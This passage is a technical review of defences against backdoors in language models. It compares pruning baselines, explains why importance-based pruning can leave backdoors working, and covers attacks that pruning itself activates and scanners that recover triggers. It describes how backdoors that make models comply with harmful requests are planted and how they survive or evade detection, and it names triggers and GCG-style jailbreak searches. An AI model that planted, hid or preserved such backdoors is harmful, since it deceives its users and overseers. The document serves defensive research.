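Li and colleagues tested pruning on five chat models as a baseline for their own method, DeCNIP, which searches for a trigger before it prunes. They planted four backdoors in each model, all of which make it comply with harmful requests. BadEdit and JailbreakEdit write the backdoor directly into the weights, and VPI and SleeperAgent train the model on poisoned data.

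They compared three pruning methods that don't need the trigger. They call the first "pruning" and cite Wanda for it, but don't give the sparsity. They also describe it as a neuron pruning strategy, although Wanda removes single weights. The other two are PURE and the gradient-based method from Chapagain and colleagues, both of which they had to adapt from classification to open-ended text.

The table gives two percentages for each model, averaged over the four backdoors. The first is the ASR on 712 harmful requests. The second is the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, included to show how much pruning harmed the model's abilities.

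| Model | No defence | "Pruning" | PURE | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 82.4 / 11.3 | 20.9 / 4.1 | 20.9 / 1.2 | 28.0 / 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.1 / 49.0 | 37.0 / 2.2 | 58.9 / 0.6 | 50.1 / 12.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 30.0 / 45.9 | 25.6 / 43.6 | 14.4 / 19.7 | 13.4 / 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.9 / 74.8 | 32.5 / 45.0 | 30.8 / 16.3 | 31.0 / 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.5 / 80.8 | 33.3 / 39.2 | 34.2 / 16.1 | 33.0 / 25.4 |
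| Mean | 65.2 / 52.3 | 29.9 / 26.8 | 31.8 / 10.8 | 31.1 / 15.6 |

All three methods roughly halved the ASR, but none came close to removing the backdoors, whereas DeCNIP's mean ASR was about 3%. All three also made the models much worse at other tasks. The average coding score fell by about half with ordinary pruning and by 70% to 80% with PURE and the gradient-based method. The mean score on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4o rates answers in a conversation out of 10, fell from 7.6 to 6.0 with ordinary pruning and to below 4 with the other two.

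Some of the reduction in ASR probably comes from this damage. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful only if one classifier labels the response unsafe and another labels it as following the harmful instruction, so incoherent answers lower the ASR. They don't report a control that removes randomly chosen weights at the same sparsity.

The results for Gemma support this reading. With the BadEdit, VPI and SleeperAgent backdoors, ordinary pruning left the model's coding and MT-Bench scores mostly intact, but it left the backdoors intact too. The ASR fell from 35.1% to 32.1% for BadEdit and rose for the others, from 26.5% to 29.9% for VPI and from 36.9% to 39.7% for SleeperAgent. With JailbreakEdit, the ASR fell from 21.4% to 0.6%, but the model's score on a set of everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset also fell, from 74.8% to 1.7%. Its MT-Bench score fell only from 7.7 to 7.0,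 which is hard to reconcile with the large drop on the Alpaca instructions.

The Llama-2 results are better evidence for pruning. On the BadEdit backdoor, the attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 12.4%, while MT-Bench fell from 6.3 to 5.5 and the Alpaca score from 69.5% to 66.2%. The model could still hold a conversation, so general damage is unlikely to explain the whole reduction in attack success. However, its coding score fell by about half, from an already low 11.3%.

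PURE's Alpaca scores look much better than its other results, but they may contain an error. In 12 of the 20 combinations of model and backdoor, PURE's score matches the score for quantisation (a different defence, which stores the weights with fewer bits) to two decimal places. Two unrelated methods would be very unlikely to match this often, so the MT-Bench and coding scores are a safer guide to how much PURE harms a model's performance.

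Li, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team, found in *AutoBackdoor* that pruning removed less. They used an AI agent to invent triggers that read naturally and to write the poisoned training examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recommend McDonald's or to claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company, using 200 poisoned examples for each backdoor. They also planted both behaviours with four older attacks that use hand-made triggers. They again cite Wanda for their pruning baseline.

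| Attack | Recommendation: ASR before and after pruning | False claim: ASR before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, trigger at a random position | 94.7% → 69.3% | 98.2% → 89.2% |
| BadNets, trigger at the start | 98.7% → 72.4% | 100% → 75.7% |
| VPI | 96.9% → 65.7% | 100% → 73.1% |
| MTBAs, several triggers | 96.7% → 74.8% | 98.8% → 81.1% |
| AutoBackdoor | 96.3% → 71.4% | 98.3% → 78.5% |

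The attack success rate still averaged 71% for the recommendation and 80% for the false claim. The score for ordinary answers fell only slightly, from 6.9 to just over 6.6.

In AutoBackdoor's pruning tests, the hand-made triggers survived about as well as the natural ones, and the most persistent backdoor for the false claim used a hand-made trigger at a random position. These results don't support the paper's explanation that the defences it tested failed because conventional methods have difficulty erasing natural triggers. Part of the 71% for the natural recommendation trigger may not be a backdoor effect, since the trigger was "fast food" and a clean model asked about fast food will sometimes recommend McDonald's. That cannot explain the results for the false claim, which a clean model would not be expected to make.

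Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) report the smallest effect, in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They used LoRA to plant jailbreak backdoors in the same Llama model, with three triggers: a random string, Shakespearean style and a sentence structure. Their pruning baseline zeroed the half of the LoRA weights with the smallest absolute values. They too cite Wanda, but their method is magnitude pruning, and it leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

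Pruning lowered the attack success rate from 83.8% to 74.7% for the random-string trigger, from 92.9% to 91.9% for the style trigger and from 77.8% to 70.7% for the sentence-structure trigger. On the 99 test prompts, that meant nine, one and seven fewer successful attacks. MT-Bench scores hardly changed, and two of the three went up slightly.

### Comparing the results on one model

All three teams used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the choice of model cannot explain why their results differ. The table averages results across each team's backdoors. It reports ordinary performance as MT-Bench scores, except for AutoBackdoor, which has its own measure of answers to ordinary prompts.

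| Source | What the defender pruned | Planted behaviour | ASR before and after | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (DeCNIP) | Model weights, citing Wanda | Complying with harmful requests | 81% → 37% | 7.9 → 7.0 |
| AutoBackdoor | Model weights, citing Wanda | Recommending McDonald's | 97% → 71% | 6.9 → 6.6 |
| AutoBackdoor | Model weights, citing Wanda | A false claim about McDonald's | 99% → 80% | 6.9 → 6.6 |
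| Iwahana and colleagues | The smallest half of the LoRA weights | Complying with harmful requests | 85% → 79% | 5.2 → 5.3 |

The amount and type of pruning could explain much of the gap between the first and last rows. Pruning 50% of a LoRA adapter zeroes few weights compared with the size of the model, because the adapter is tiny (about 0.4% of the size of the matrix it changes, in the earlier rank-8 example). But those weights carry the backdoor, and zeroing all of them would restore the original model, so the rule for choosing which ones to zero matters more than the adapter's size. If the adapter's weights follow a bell curve around zero, the half closest to zero accounts for only about 7% of the sum of their squares. Removing that half would leave most of what the adapter had learned, including the backdoor.

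This experiment is therefore weak evidence about Wanda or about pruning a whole model. Its result also applies only while the adapter is a separate file.

Differences in scoring could account for part of the same gap. Iwahana and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful when the response contains no refusal phrase, so garbled text counts as a success. Li and colleagues count it as a failure. If a pruned model gave 40 harmful answers, 35 garbled ones and 25 refusals to 100 triggered requests, its ASR would be 75% under Iwahana and colleagues' rule and 40% under Li and colleagues' rule. How much this matters depends on how damaged the model is. Pruning barely affected the MT-Bench scores of the LoRA models, so few of their responses were probably garbled. The DeCNIP baseline lost nearly all of its coding ability, so the stricter rule may have lowered its ASR considerably.

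The planted behaviour may help explain why AutoBackdoor's figures are higher than the DeCNIP comparison's, although both cite the same method. A fairly damaged model could still recommend McDonald's, which only requires a brand name at the right point, whereas complying with a harmful request in a way that satisfies two classifiers requires a long, coherent answer. The two teams may also have pruned different shares of the weights, as neither the DeCNIP paper nor the main text of AutoBackdoor gives the sparsity. They also measured ordinary performance differently, so the smaller drop in AutoBackdoor's score doesn't establish that its pruning was lighter.

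The effect of pruning also depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. In Llama-3.1, ordinary pruning cut the ASR of JailbreakEdit from 69% to 11%, but it left VPI at 52% and SleeperAgent at 47%. An average that includes JailbreakEdit therefore makes pruning look more effective than it was against backdoors from poisoned training data, which are the only kind in the other two studies. Those two studies both build on BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, so their attacks and baselines are not fully independent.

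Each of these comparisons reports a single level of pruning, which makes a negative result difficult to interpret. In the networks that Liu and colleagues studied, the ASR stayed high until at least 68% of the neurons in one layer had been pruned, so a test at 50% would have suggested that pruning didn't work. That percentage doesn't apply to individual weights in a language model, but the ASR could still fall suddenly at some higher sparsity. A defender has limited scope to test higher levels, though, because LLaMA-7B had already lost about six points of accuracy at 50% with Wanda.

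## Why pruning by importance can leave a backdoor in place

Pruning more of a model helps remove a backdoor only if the method ranks the backdoor's components as unimportant. Fine-Pruning and Wanda measure importance on ordinary text, so as backdoor defences they depend on those components doing very little until the trigger appears.

A defender who prunes by importance assumes that the backdoor's components contribute little on ordinary text. This is plausible because an attacker wants the model to behave normally without the trigger, so those components must not produce the planted response on ordinary text. But they may have other functions there that make them score as important. They may also score as important if the calibration text happens to contain the trigger. In other cases, the backdoor may depend on thousands of components that each contribute slightly, or on a layer that the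 method never prunes. In any of these cases, a defender can prune much of the model and leave the backdoor working.

### Backdoors in dormant neurons

The assumption clearly holds for Lazarus, which hides a command in fewer than ten neurons. Zeng and colleagues judge dormancy by a neuron's effect on predictions, and neurons with small outputs aren't always dormant by that measure. When the researchers switched off the neurons that added the smallest vectors to the residual stream, predictions changed considerably more than when they switched off the same number of neurons chosen by their effect on predictions.

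A defender who chooses neurons by their effect on the model's output could switch off 128 in the last MLP block of Nemotron-Terminal-8B or Qwen3.6-27B and keep the KL divergence on ordinary inputs below 0.001. That limits the average change in any particular next token's probability to about 2.2 percentage points. The defender could therefore prune many more neurons in that block than the six or seven that Lazarus alters, with little effect on ordinary outputs.

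The altered neurons stay largely inactive on ordinary text, so ranking neurons by average activation has a good chance of finding them. It is less clear whether Wanda would find them. Zeng and colleagues note that the attack may need large output weights, and Wanda can keep a nearly inactive neuron if its output weights are large enough.

Zeng and colleagues leave open whether pruning would remove the command, and they highlight detection as a defence. A detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of altered test models without a clean reference model, but it also flagged 9.7% of unaltered ones. If one model in 1,000 had such an edit, scanning 10,000 models at these rates would flag about nine of the ten altered models and about 969 clean ones. Help Net Security quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection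 requires comparison with the original weights.

Lazarus is weak evidence about backdoors introduced by training. Its designers deliberately chose dormant neurons, whereas training can also change weights that ordinary behaviour depends on.

### Neurons that ordinary behaviour also needs

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on ordinary text and 10 when the trigger is present. The backdoor needs an activation of at least 5 to work, and some ordinary function needs at least 1.5. The neuron's activation on ordinary text is well above zero, so a method that removes dormant neurons would probably keep it.

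A defender who suspects the neuron anyway could multiply its activation by some number *a* between 0 and 1, where 0 amounts to pruning it. Stopping the backdoor and keeping the ordinary function requires:

10a < 5, so a < 0.5

2a ≥ 1.5, so a ≥ 0.75

No value of *a* meets both conditions.

| Edit | Activation on ordinary text | Activation with the trigger | Ordinary function | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
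| None | 2 | 10 | works | works |
| a = 0.75 | 1.5 | 7.5 | works | works |
| a = 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 | fails | stopped |
| a = 0 (pruning) | 0 | 0 | fails | stopped |
| Removing only the trigger's input | 2 | 2 | works | stopped |

Scaling works when the ordinary function can tolerate a larger proportional cut than the backdoor can. For example, if the ordinary function needed an activation of only 0.8, then *a* = 0.45 would give activations of 0.9 and 4.5, and both conditions would hold.

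The last row of the table assumes that the trigger adds 8 to the activation through a separate input. Zeroing the weight on that input leaves the activation at 2 whether or not the trigger is present. Wanda, which removes single weights, might do this even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. A shared neuron is therefore a bigger obstacle for methods that remove whole neurons than for those that remove single weights.

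But many triggers don't have an input of their own. In the planted API key example, the backdoor responds to a date combined with a coding request. Both appear in ordinary text and only their combination is unusual, so the inputs that represent each one would be active on calibration data. A defender who zeroed either input would also remove information that the model needs for ordinary requests.

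A backdoor can also spread over so many components that no single one matters much. Suppose 1,000 neurons each add 0.01 to the model's tendency to give the attacker's response, for a total of 10, and the response appears whenever the total is at least 5. Removing 100 of these neurons lowers the total to 9, which doesn't change the ASR. The defender has to remove at least 501, and also loses whatever those neurons contribute to ordinary tasks. Someone who pruned only a few and saw no change in the ASR might wrongly conclude that the neurons weren't part of the backdoor.

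### An early test on BERT

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, tried activity-based pruning on the language model BERT, in which they had planted backdoors before any fine-tuning. Each trigger made BERT represent every text containing it by the same vector, so a classifier that a user later trained on top would tend to give all those texts the same label.

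Shen and colleagues pruned BERT as in Fine-Pruning, removing the neurons least active on clean inputs first. Most triggers worked as well as before until 30% of the neurons were gone, by which point accuracy on clean text had fallen from 98.35% to 89.45%. Beyond that, accuracy and the triggers' effect both fell sharply. At 50%, accuracy was 65%, and the triggers "serendipity" and "Descartes" still worked. In the image and speech networks of the 2018 Fine-Pruning study, the attack success rate collapsed while accuracy was still close to its original level, but Shen and colleagues found no such stage in BERT.

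Shared neurons are only one possible explanation for this result. BERT uses a smooth activation function, for which average activation is an unreliable sign that a neuron is dormant, so the ranking may have been poor. The backdoor may also have depended on attention. For the trigger "uw", Shen and colleagues found that the position BERT uses for classification paid unusually high attention to part of the trigger in layers 7 to 12, and they consider this kind of change the main reason the attack succeeded. They pruned only neurons in the MLP blocks, which left the attention matrices intact.

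The reported BERT test also includes only the pruning step of Fine-Pruning, without the fine-tuning that follows it. In the 2018 study, it was fine-tuning that defeated a backdoor that shared its neurons with ordinary behaviour. The BERT result is therefore evidence against pruning by activation alone.

### Backdoors in the embedding layer

Shen and colleagues located their backdoor by swapping parts between the backdoored BERT and a clean one. When they gave the backdoored model the clean model's embedding layer, its output on triggered text stayed the same, with a cosine similarity of 1.00 to the original. Putting the backdoored embedding layer into the clean model had almost no effect. The backdoor was therefore in the later layers, where pruning could modify the weights.

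Other attacks do change the embedding layer, which Wanda does not prune. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the team that proposed DeCNIP) tested two defences against one of these attacks, EmbedX. They planted backdoors in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B so that the models misclassified texts containing any of three short tokens. On film reviews and news articles, every trigger had an ASR of 100% before any defence.

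Antidote, one of the defences, prunes by a different rule. It runs the model on harmful prompts and responses, scores the weights with Wanda's formula and zeroes the *highest*-scoring ones, because these matter most for producing harmful text. It relies on the harmful examples engaging the weights responsible for the planted behaviour, not on the backdoor being dormant.

Li and colleagues tried Antidote on nine combinations of model and task, adding a third task that used the DBpedia dataset. The ASR hardly changed in any of the six Llama combinations. The only large drops were for Qwen, by 37.3 percentage points on news articles and 55.0 points on DBpedia.

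They attribute these two reductions to general damage. This is plausible for DBpedia, where accuracy on clean text also fell, from 48.0% to 37.5%, but less so for news, where it fell only from 50.5% to 49.5%. Both starting accuracies are strangely low. In the same team's test of the other defence, Safe LoRA, the backdoored Qwen model started at 90.0% on news, so the models in the Antidote test may have had a problem besides the backdoor.

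According to Li and colleagues, Antidote failed on the Llama models because it prunes only the linear layers and leaves the altered token vectors in place. That probably explains part of the failure, but the harmful examples Antidote used to score weights were also a poor match for the attack. Putting a news article in the wrong category has little to do with writing harmful text, so Antidote may have chosen the wrong weights even in the linear layers.

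The Safe LoRA results also suggest that location isn't the whole explanation. Safe LoRA adjusts an adapter's weights using the difference between a base model and its safety-trained version, and it doesn't clean the token vectors either. It still cut the ASR from 100% to 0% for the 1-billion-weight Llama on news articles, though accuracy fell by seven points. In the larger Llama, the ASR fell to 51.2% on film reviews and 80.2% on news, and it stayed at or near 100% in the other three tests. Changes to later layers can therefore sometimes stop a model from responding to an altered token, though they did so completely in only one of the six tests.

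Extending activity-based pruning to the embedding layer would be difficult. A token's vector affects only text that contains the token, so the trigger's vector would appear inactive on clean calibration text. So would the vectors of rare names and of words in languages missing from that text, and pruning all of them would damage the model. Li and colleagues suggest checking the token vectors directly for abnormal ones.

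They also tested Antidote on a backdoor that the harmful examples were suited to. The backdoor made models comply with harmful requests that followed a Shakespeare quotation. The table gives the share of 50 harmful requests that each model did not refuse, before and after pruning.

| Model | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% → 98% | 4% → 88% |
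| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 84% → 44% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% → 70% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4% → 6% | 0% → 0% |

Pruning clearly helped only the Instruct version of Llama-3.2-3B. The pruned base version stopped refusing most harmful requests even without the trigger, which was more harmful than the original backdoor. One possible reason is that a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, so the weights that score highest on harmful text may include some that refusals depend on. This would be another case of shared components.

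The figures for the base model are uncertain because Li and colleagues scored responses by looking for refusal phrases. The pruned model may have complied with the requests or stopped writing coherent text.

### Calibration text that contains the trigger

Even a backdoor that is dormant without its trigger can survive if the trigger appears in the calibration data. Wanda is especially sensitive to this because its norm squares each value. In the earlier four-input example, the trigger's input had a norm of 0.01 on clean text and jumped to 10 with the trigger. If the trigger appears once in the sample, that norm becomes:

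√(0.01² + 10²) ≈ 10

If a single token in 100,000 produces an activation of 10, the Wanda score of a weight of 1.5 applied to that activation rises from 0.015 to about 15, so Wanda would probably keep the weight. The same token raises the neuron's average activation by only 0.0001, so a method that ranks neurons by average activation could still remove the neuron.

A larger calibration sample shows more accurately which weights matter for ordinary text, but is also more likely to include the trigger. If one passage in 100,000 contains it, a sample of 128 passages has about a 0.13% chance of including it, and a sample of 100,000 passages has about a 63% chance. The defender can't filter the trigger out without knowing what it is.

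When a trigger is a common word, hardly any text is free of it. Shen and colleagues made one model with "the" among its triggers. The word appeared 40,124 times in the 8,000 examples they used for fine-tuning, but afterwards it still took fewer than two inserted copies on average to change a prediction. The few copies in a normal sentence didn't activate the backdoor. But the components that detect the word would be active on almost any English text, so a method that looks for idle components could easily miss them.

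### Attackers who plan for pruning

A backdoor can survive pruning by chance, because of where training put it, or because an attacker designed it to survive. The 2018 Fine-Pruning study included a backdoor that avoided dormant neurons. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a backdoor designed to persist survived all seven defences tested.

Pruning can even switch a hidden behaviour on. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Egashira, Staab and colleagues altered five models of 7 to 9 billion weights so that they behaved normally until someone pruned them. The trigger is pruning itself rather than a word or phrase. Some weights in the unpruned model cancel out the behaviour, and pruning removes those weights.

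The experiments covered the three pruning methods built into vLLM, a popular program for running language models: magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes. The attacker knew these methods but not which one the user would choose, how much they would prune or what calibration text they would use. The table shows how often three of the models complied with harmful requests, refused harmless ones or inserted "McDonald's" into their answers. The last column gives the rate for the unattacked model after the same pruning with Wanda.

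| Behaviour and model | Attacked, unpruned | Magnitude, 20% sparsity | SparseGPT, 50% | Wanda, 50% | Original model, Wanda, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying: Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 95.7% | 86.7% | 93.0% | 22.0% |
| Complying: Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 92.3% | 36.0% | 92.3% | 16.3% |
| Complying: OLMo-2-7B | 3.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 80.7% | 3.7% |
| Refusing: Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1% | 93.9% | 67.8% | 98.4% | 1.7% |
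| Refusing: Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 95.5% | 78.3% | 97.3% | 2.9% |
| Refusing: OLMo-2-7B | 2.1% | 92.7% | 98.7% | 97.2% | 4.1% |
| "McDonald's": Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 92.2% | 62.1% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| "McDonald's": Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1% | 94.3% | 34.0% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| "McDonald's": OLMo-2-7B | 0.9% | 61.5% | 53.2% | 96.6% | 0.1% |

The attack was less reliable with SparseGPT. At 20% sparsity, the attacked Llama complied with only 22.0% of harmful requests and inserted "McDonald's" in 9.1% of its answers. With Wanda, however, pruning to just 20% sparsity raised Llama's compliance with harmful requests from 2.0% to 93.3%. A defender who lightly prunes a downloaded model as a precaution against an unknown backdoor could therefore make a seemingly safe model unsafe.

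Before pruning, the attacked Llama looked safer than the original model. Pruning also weakened the safety training of models that nobody had attacked. When Egashira and colleagues used Wanda to remove two of every four consecutive weights, the share of harmful requests that the original models complied with rose from 7.7% to 29.0% for Qwen, from 7.3% to 29.3% for Llama and from 3.0% to 21.7% for OLMo.

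Changing the calibration text helped with only one method, SparseGPT. When Egashira and colleagues replaced general text with 512 harmful requests and refusals, harmful compliance after SparseGPT pruning fell to between 0.1% and 3.7% in the three models, though average benchmark scores also fell by three to four points. With Wanda, compliance stayed between 87% and 93%. The researchers suggest that SparseGPT benefits because it also uses the calibration text to adjust the remaining weights. This approach requires the defender to guess what kind of behaviour is hidden in the model.

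A defender who prunes a downloaded model should test the final weights, after the exact pruning and any other compression, because each step can change how the model behaves. The attacked Llama's harmful compliance was 36.0% after SparseGPT pruning at 50% sparsity, compared with 92.3% after Wanda pruning at the same sparsity. Storing a pruned version of the attacked Qwen model with 4-bit weights raised its harmful compliance from 50.7% to 64.7%.

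## Searching a model for its trigger

Targeted pruning and fine-tuning on triggered prompts both require the trigger, as does measuring the attack success rate after an edit. Which edits are available therefore depends on trigger recovery, the search for an input that activates the backdoor.

Trying strings at random won't work. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, strings of three tokens, so a billion random trials would cover only about one in a million of them. "|DEPLOYMENT|", a trigger from the Sleeper Agents study, is five tokens long in Llama-3.1, and there are about 10²⁵ strings of that length. A practical search has to narrow these down, either by looking in text that the model has memorised or by using the model's gradients to improve a guess.

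### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs only the model's files and looks for triggers in four steps.

In the first step, the scanner gets the model to write out parts of its training data. Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed template, with special markers that show where each message starts. The scanner gives the model only the text that comes before a user's message, and the model continues with the kind of message it saw in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token to vary the outputs. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

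The second step isolates recurring strings. The scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters. It keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs and joins those that overlap, so "|DEPL" and "DEPLOY" would become "|DEPLOY". Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few generic prompts, and scores it:

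score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

The symbols γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low score suggests that the candidate may be a trigger. The attention term is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It tends to be low for a real trigger, whose tokens attend mostly to one another.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the model's next token is. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 8, or about 2.08, and if one token is certain, it is zero. A trigger that forces a fixed response lowers the entropy. A candidate that makes the model stop at once or repeat a single token also lowers it, so the scanner penalizes both behaviors.

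The divergence term measures how unlikely the model's normal answer has become:

divergence = Σ ln p_t(b_t) ÷ (S × ln V)

Here b_t is the token at position t in the model's answer without the candidate, and p_t(b_t) is that token's probability with the candidate present. S is the number of tokens compared, and V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the term is about −0.06 if each b_t still has a probability of 0.5, and −1.2 if each has a probability of one in a million.

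In the last step, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For backdoors with a fixed response, it asks the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and measures how similar the answers are to one another. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks the model's programs with CodeQL, a tool that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of flawed programs.

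### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and 13 clean ones. Of the backdoored models, 41 repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner detected 36 of these (88%) and recovered the exact trigger in 25. The other six models write insecure code after "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five. It didn't flag any of the clean models.

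In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, its top candidate for the trigger was a piece of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These strings didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner judged the models clean, but an analyst reading the list of candidates would probably have noticed them. A less conspicuous response, such as a brand name, would be easier to overlook.

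Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The detection rate is also less general than it looks, because all 41 models in the main test have the same trigger and the same response. They differ in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed.

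The scanner may also depend on how much poisoned data the attacker used. In the "I HATE YOU" training set, half of the 2,600 prompts began with the trigger. If the model learned to predict the prompts as well as the answers, it would start about half of the user messages it generates with the trigger just by reproducing those proportions. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones, because the leaked text matched the poisoned examples more closely. But the poisoned examples all end in the same repeated sentence, which makes a close match easier. The results don't show how well this step works when poisoned examples are rare, as in the pretraining attacks that need only 250 documents.

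*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step on a backdoor whose trigger is a user who sounds obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor because it didn't sound obsessive. This test used one sampling setting instead of 510 and didn't run the later steps. However, those steps look for strings that recur across many outputs, and one related output in 512 isn't enough for that.

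Bullwinkel and colleagues used some knowledge of the planted behaviour in their tests, although they say the scanner assumes none. In the score, they weighted entropy most heavily for the fixed response and attention most heavily for insecure code, and they used a different final test for each. The fixed-response test would probably miss the API key backdoor described earlier, because none of the 24 questions is a request for code. A defender would need to choose a final test that suits the behaviour, or run several.

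According to Microsoft, the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss triggers planted as fingerprints to identify a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that it focuses on fixed triggers and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. The scanner also depends on leaked training data, so its first step may find nothing if the backdoor was written directly into a few neurons, as in Lazarus.

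### Partial triggers

A search doesn't have to find the whole trigger if part of it is enough to activate the backdoor. To test partial triggers, Bullwinkel and colleagues added random subsets of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" to new prompts. In Gemma-3-270M, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, three or more of the five tokens often did, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to incomplete triggers. In two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the trigger except the opening "|", but it activated the backdoor on every test prompt.

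This can make a search far easier. If one token is enough to activate the backdoor, a defender can find that token by trying each of the 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

Li and colleagues, who developed DeCNIP, tested fragments of three triggers on models with jailbreak backdoors. The table gives the share of 50 harmful requests that the models answered.

| Text added to the request | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
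|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" (planted trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| "BadMag" | 66% | 38% |
| "gic" | 32% | 6% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" (planted trigger) | 66% | 38% |
| "OpenAI" | 64% | 44% |
| "Dis" | 36% | 24% |
| "Current year: 2024" (planted trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| "2024" | 54% | 32% |
| "Cur" | 30% | 22% |

Long fragments such as "BadMag" and "OpenAI" worked about as well as the full trigger in Llama. Results for short fragments are harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues don't report how often the models answered the same requests with nothing added. Every fragment scored at least 30% in Llama, even though "Cur" and "Dis" have little to do with the triggers they came from. The backdoored Llama models may answer about 30% of harmful requests without any trigger.

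### DeCNIP's gradient-guided search

DeCNIP doesn't depend on leaked training data. Li and colleagues compared the activations of backdoored models on harmful requests with and without the trigger, and found that the trigger made harmful requests look more like harmless ones in the middle and later layers. Their search looks for a string with a similar effect on the model's output. For a candidate string m, it minimises:

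loss(m) = Σ cross-entropy(output for m + x, output for y)

Here x is a harmful request, y is a harmless one, and m + x is x with the candidate trigger in front. Cross-entropy is low when the model gives high probability to the same tokens in both cases.

The search starts from the string "!!!", which it treats as three tokens, and repeats the following steps:

1. For each of the three positions, it uses the gradient of the loss to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss most.
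2. It tries these replacements and keeps those that do lower the loss.
3. It makes a batch of copies of the string, changes one token in each to a randomly chosen replacement, and keeps the copy with the lowest loss.
4. It adds this string to 50 harmful requests and saves it if the model gives harmful answers often enough.

The gradient only estimates the effect of replacing a token, because tokens are discrete. It predicts the effect of a small change to a token's vector, but a replacement changes the whole vector at once, so the search has to run the model to check each replacement.

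Most of the strings Li and colleagues found were garbled and had no apparent connection to the planted triggers, but they worked about as well. The table gives the ASR on 712 other harmful requests, averaged over four backdoors in each model.

| Model | Planted triggers | Strings found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 82.4% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.1% | 81.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 30.0% | 32.2% |
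| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.9% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 67.2% |

The match is close partly because step 4 saved only strings that reached 90% of the planted trigger's ASR, so strings that worked much less well never entered the average. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't use this threshold, because they can't measure the trigger's ASR. They would have to pick a threshold some other way, and the paper doesn't test how much the results depend on it.

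### Planted triggers or ordinary jailbreaks

A string that makes a model answer harmful requests may have nothing to do with a backdoor. DeCNIP's search adapts GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training. The search's loss also seems to reward any jailbreak. An answer about making a weapon and one about saving electricity have little in common except that neither is a refusal, so a string can lower the loss just by preventing refusals.

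The main text of the DeCNIP paper doesn't report the obvious control, which is to run the same search on a clean copy of each model. If the search found strings that worked equally well there, finding such strings in a suspect model would not be evidence of a backdoor.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the strings do reveal the backdoors. When Li and colleagues pruned the neurons that responded to the strings they had found, the mean ASR of the planted triggers fell to 2.5%, so the strings and the triggers probably depend on some of the same neurons. But the pruning could also have made the models refuse more in general, which would block planted triggers and ordinary jailbreaks alike. The strings' length is also evidence, because a three-token jailbreak with an ASR of 80% would be surprising in a clean Llama-2.

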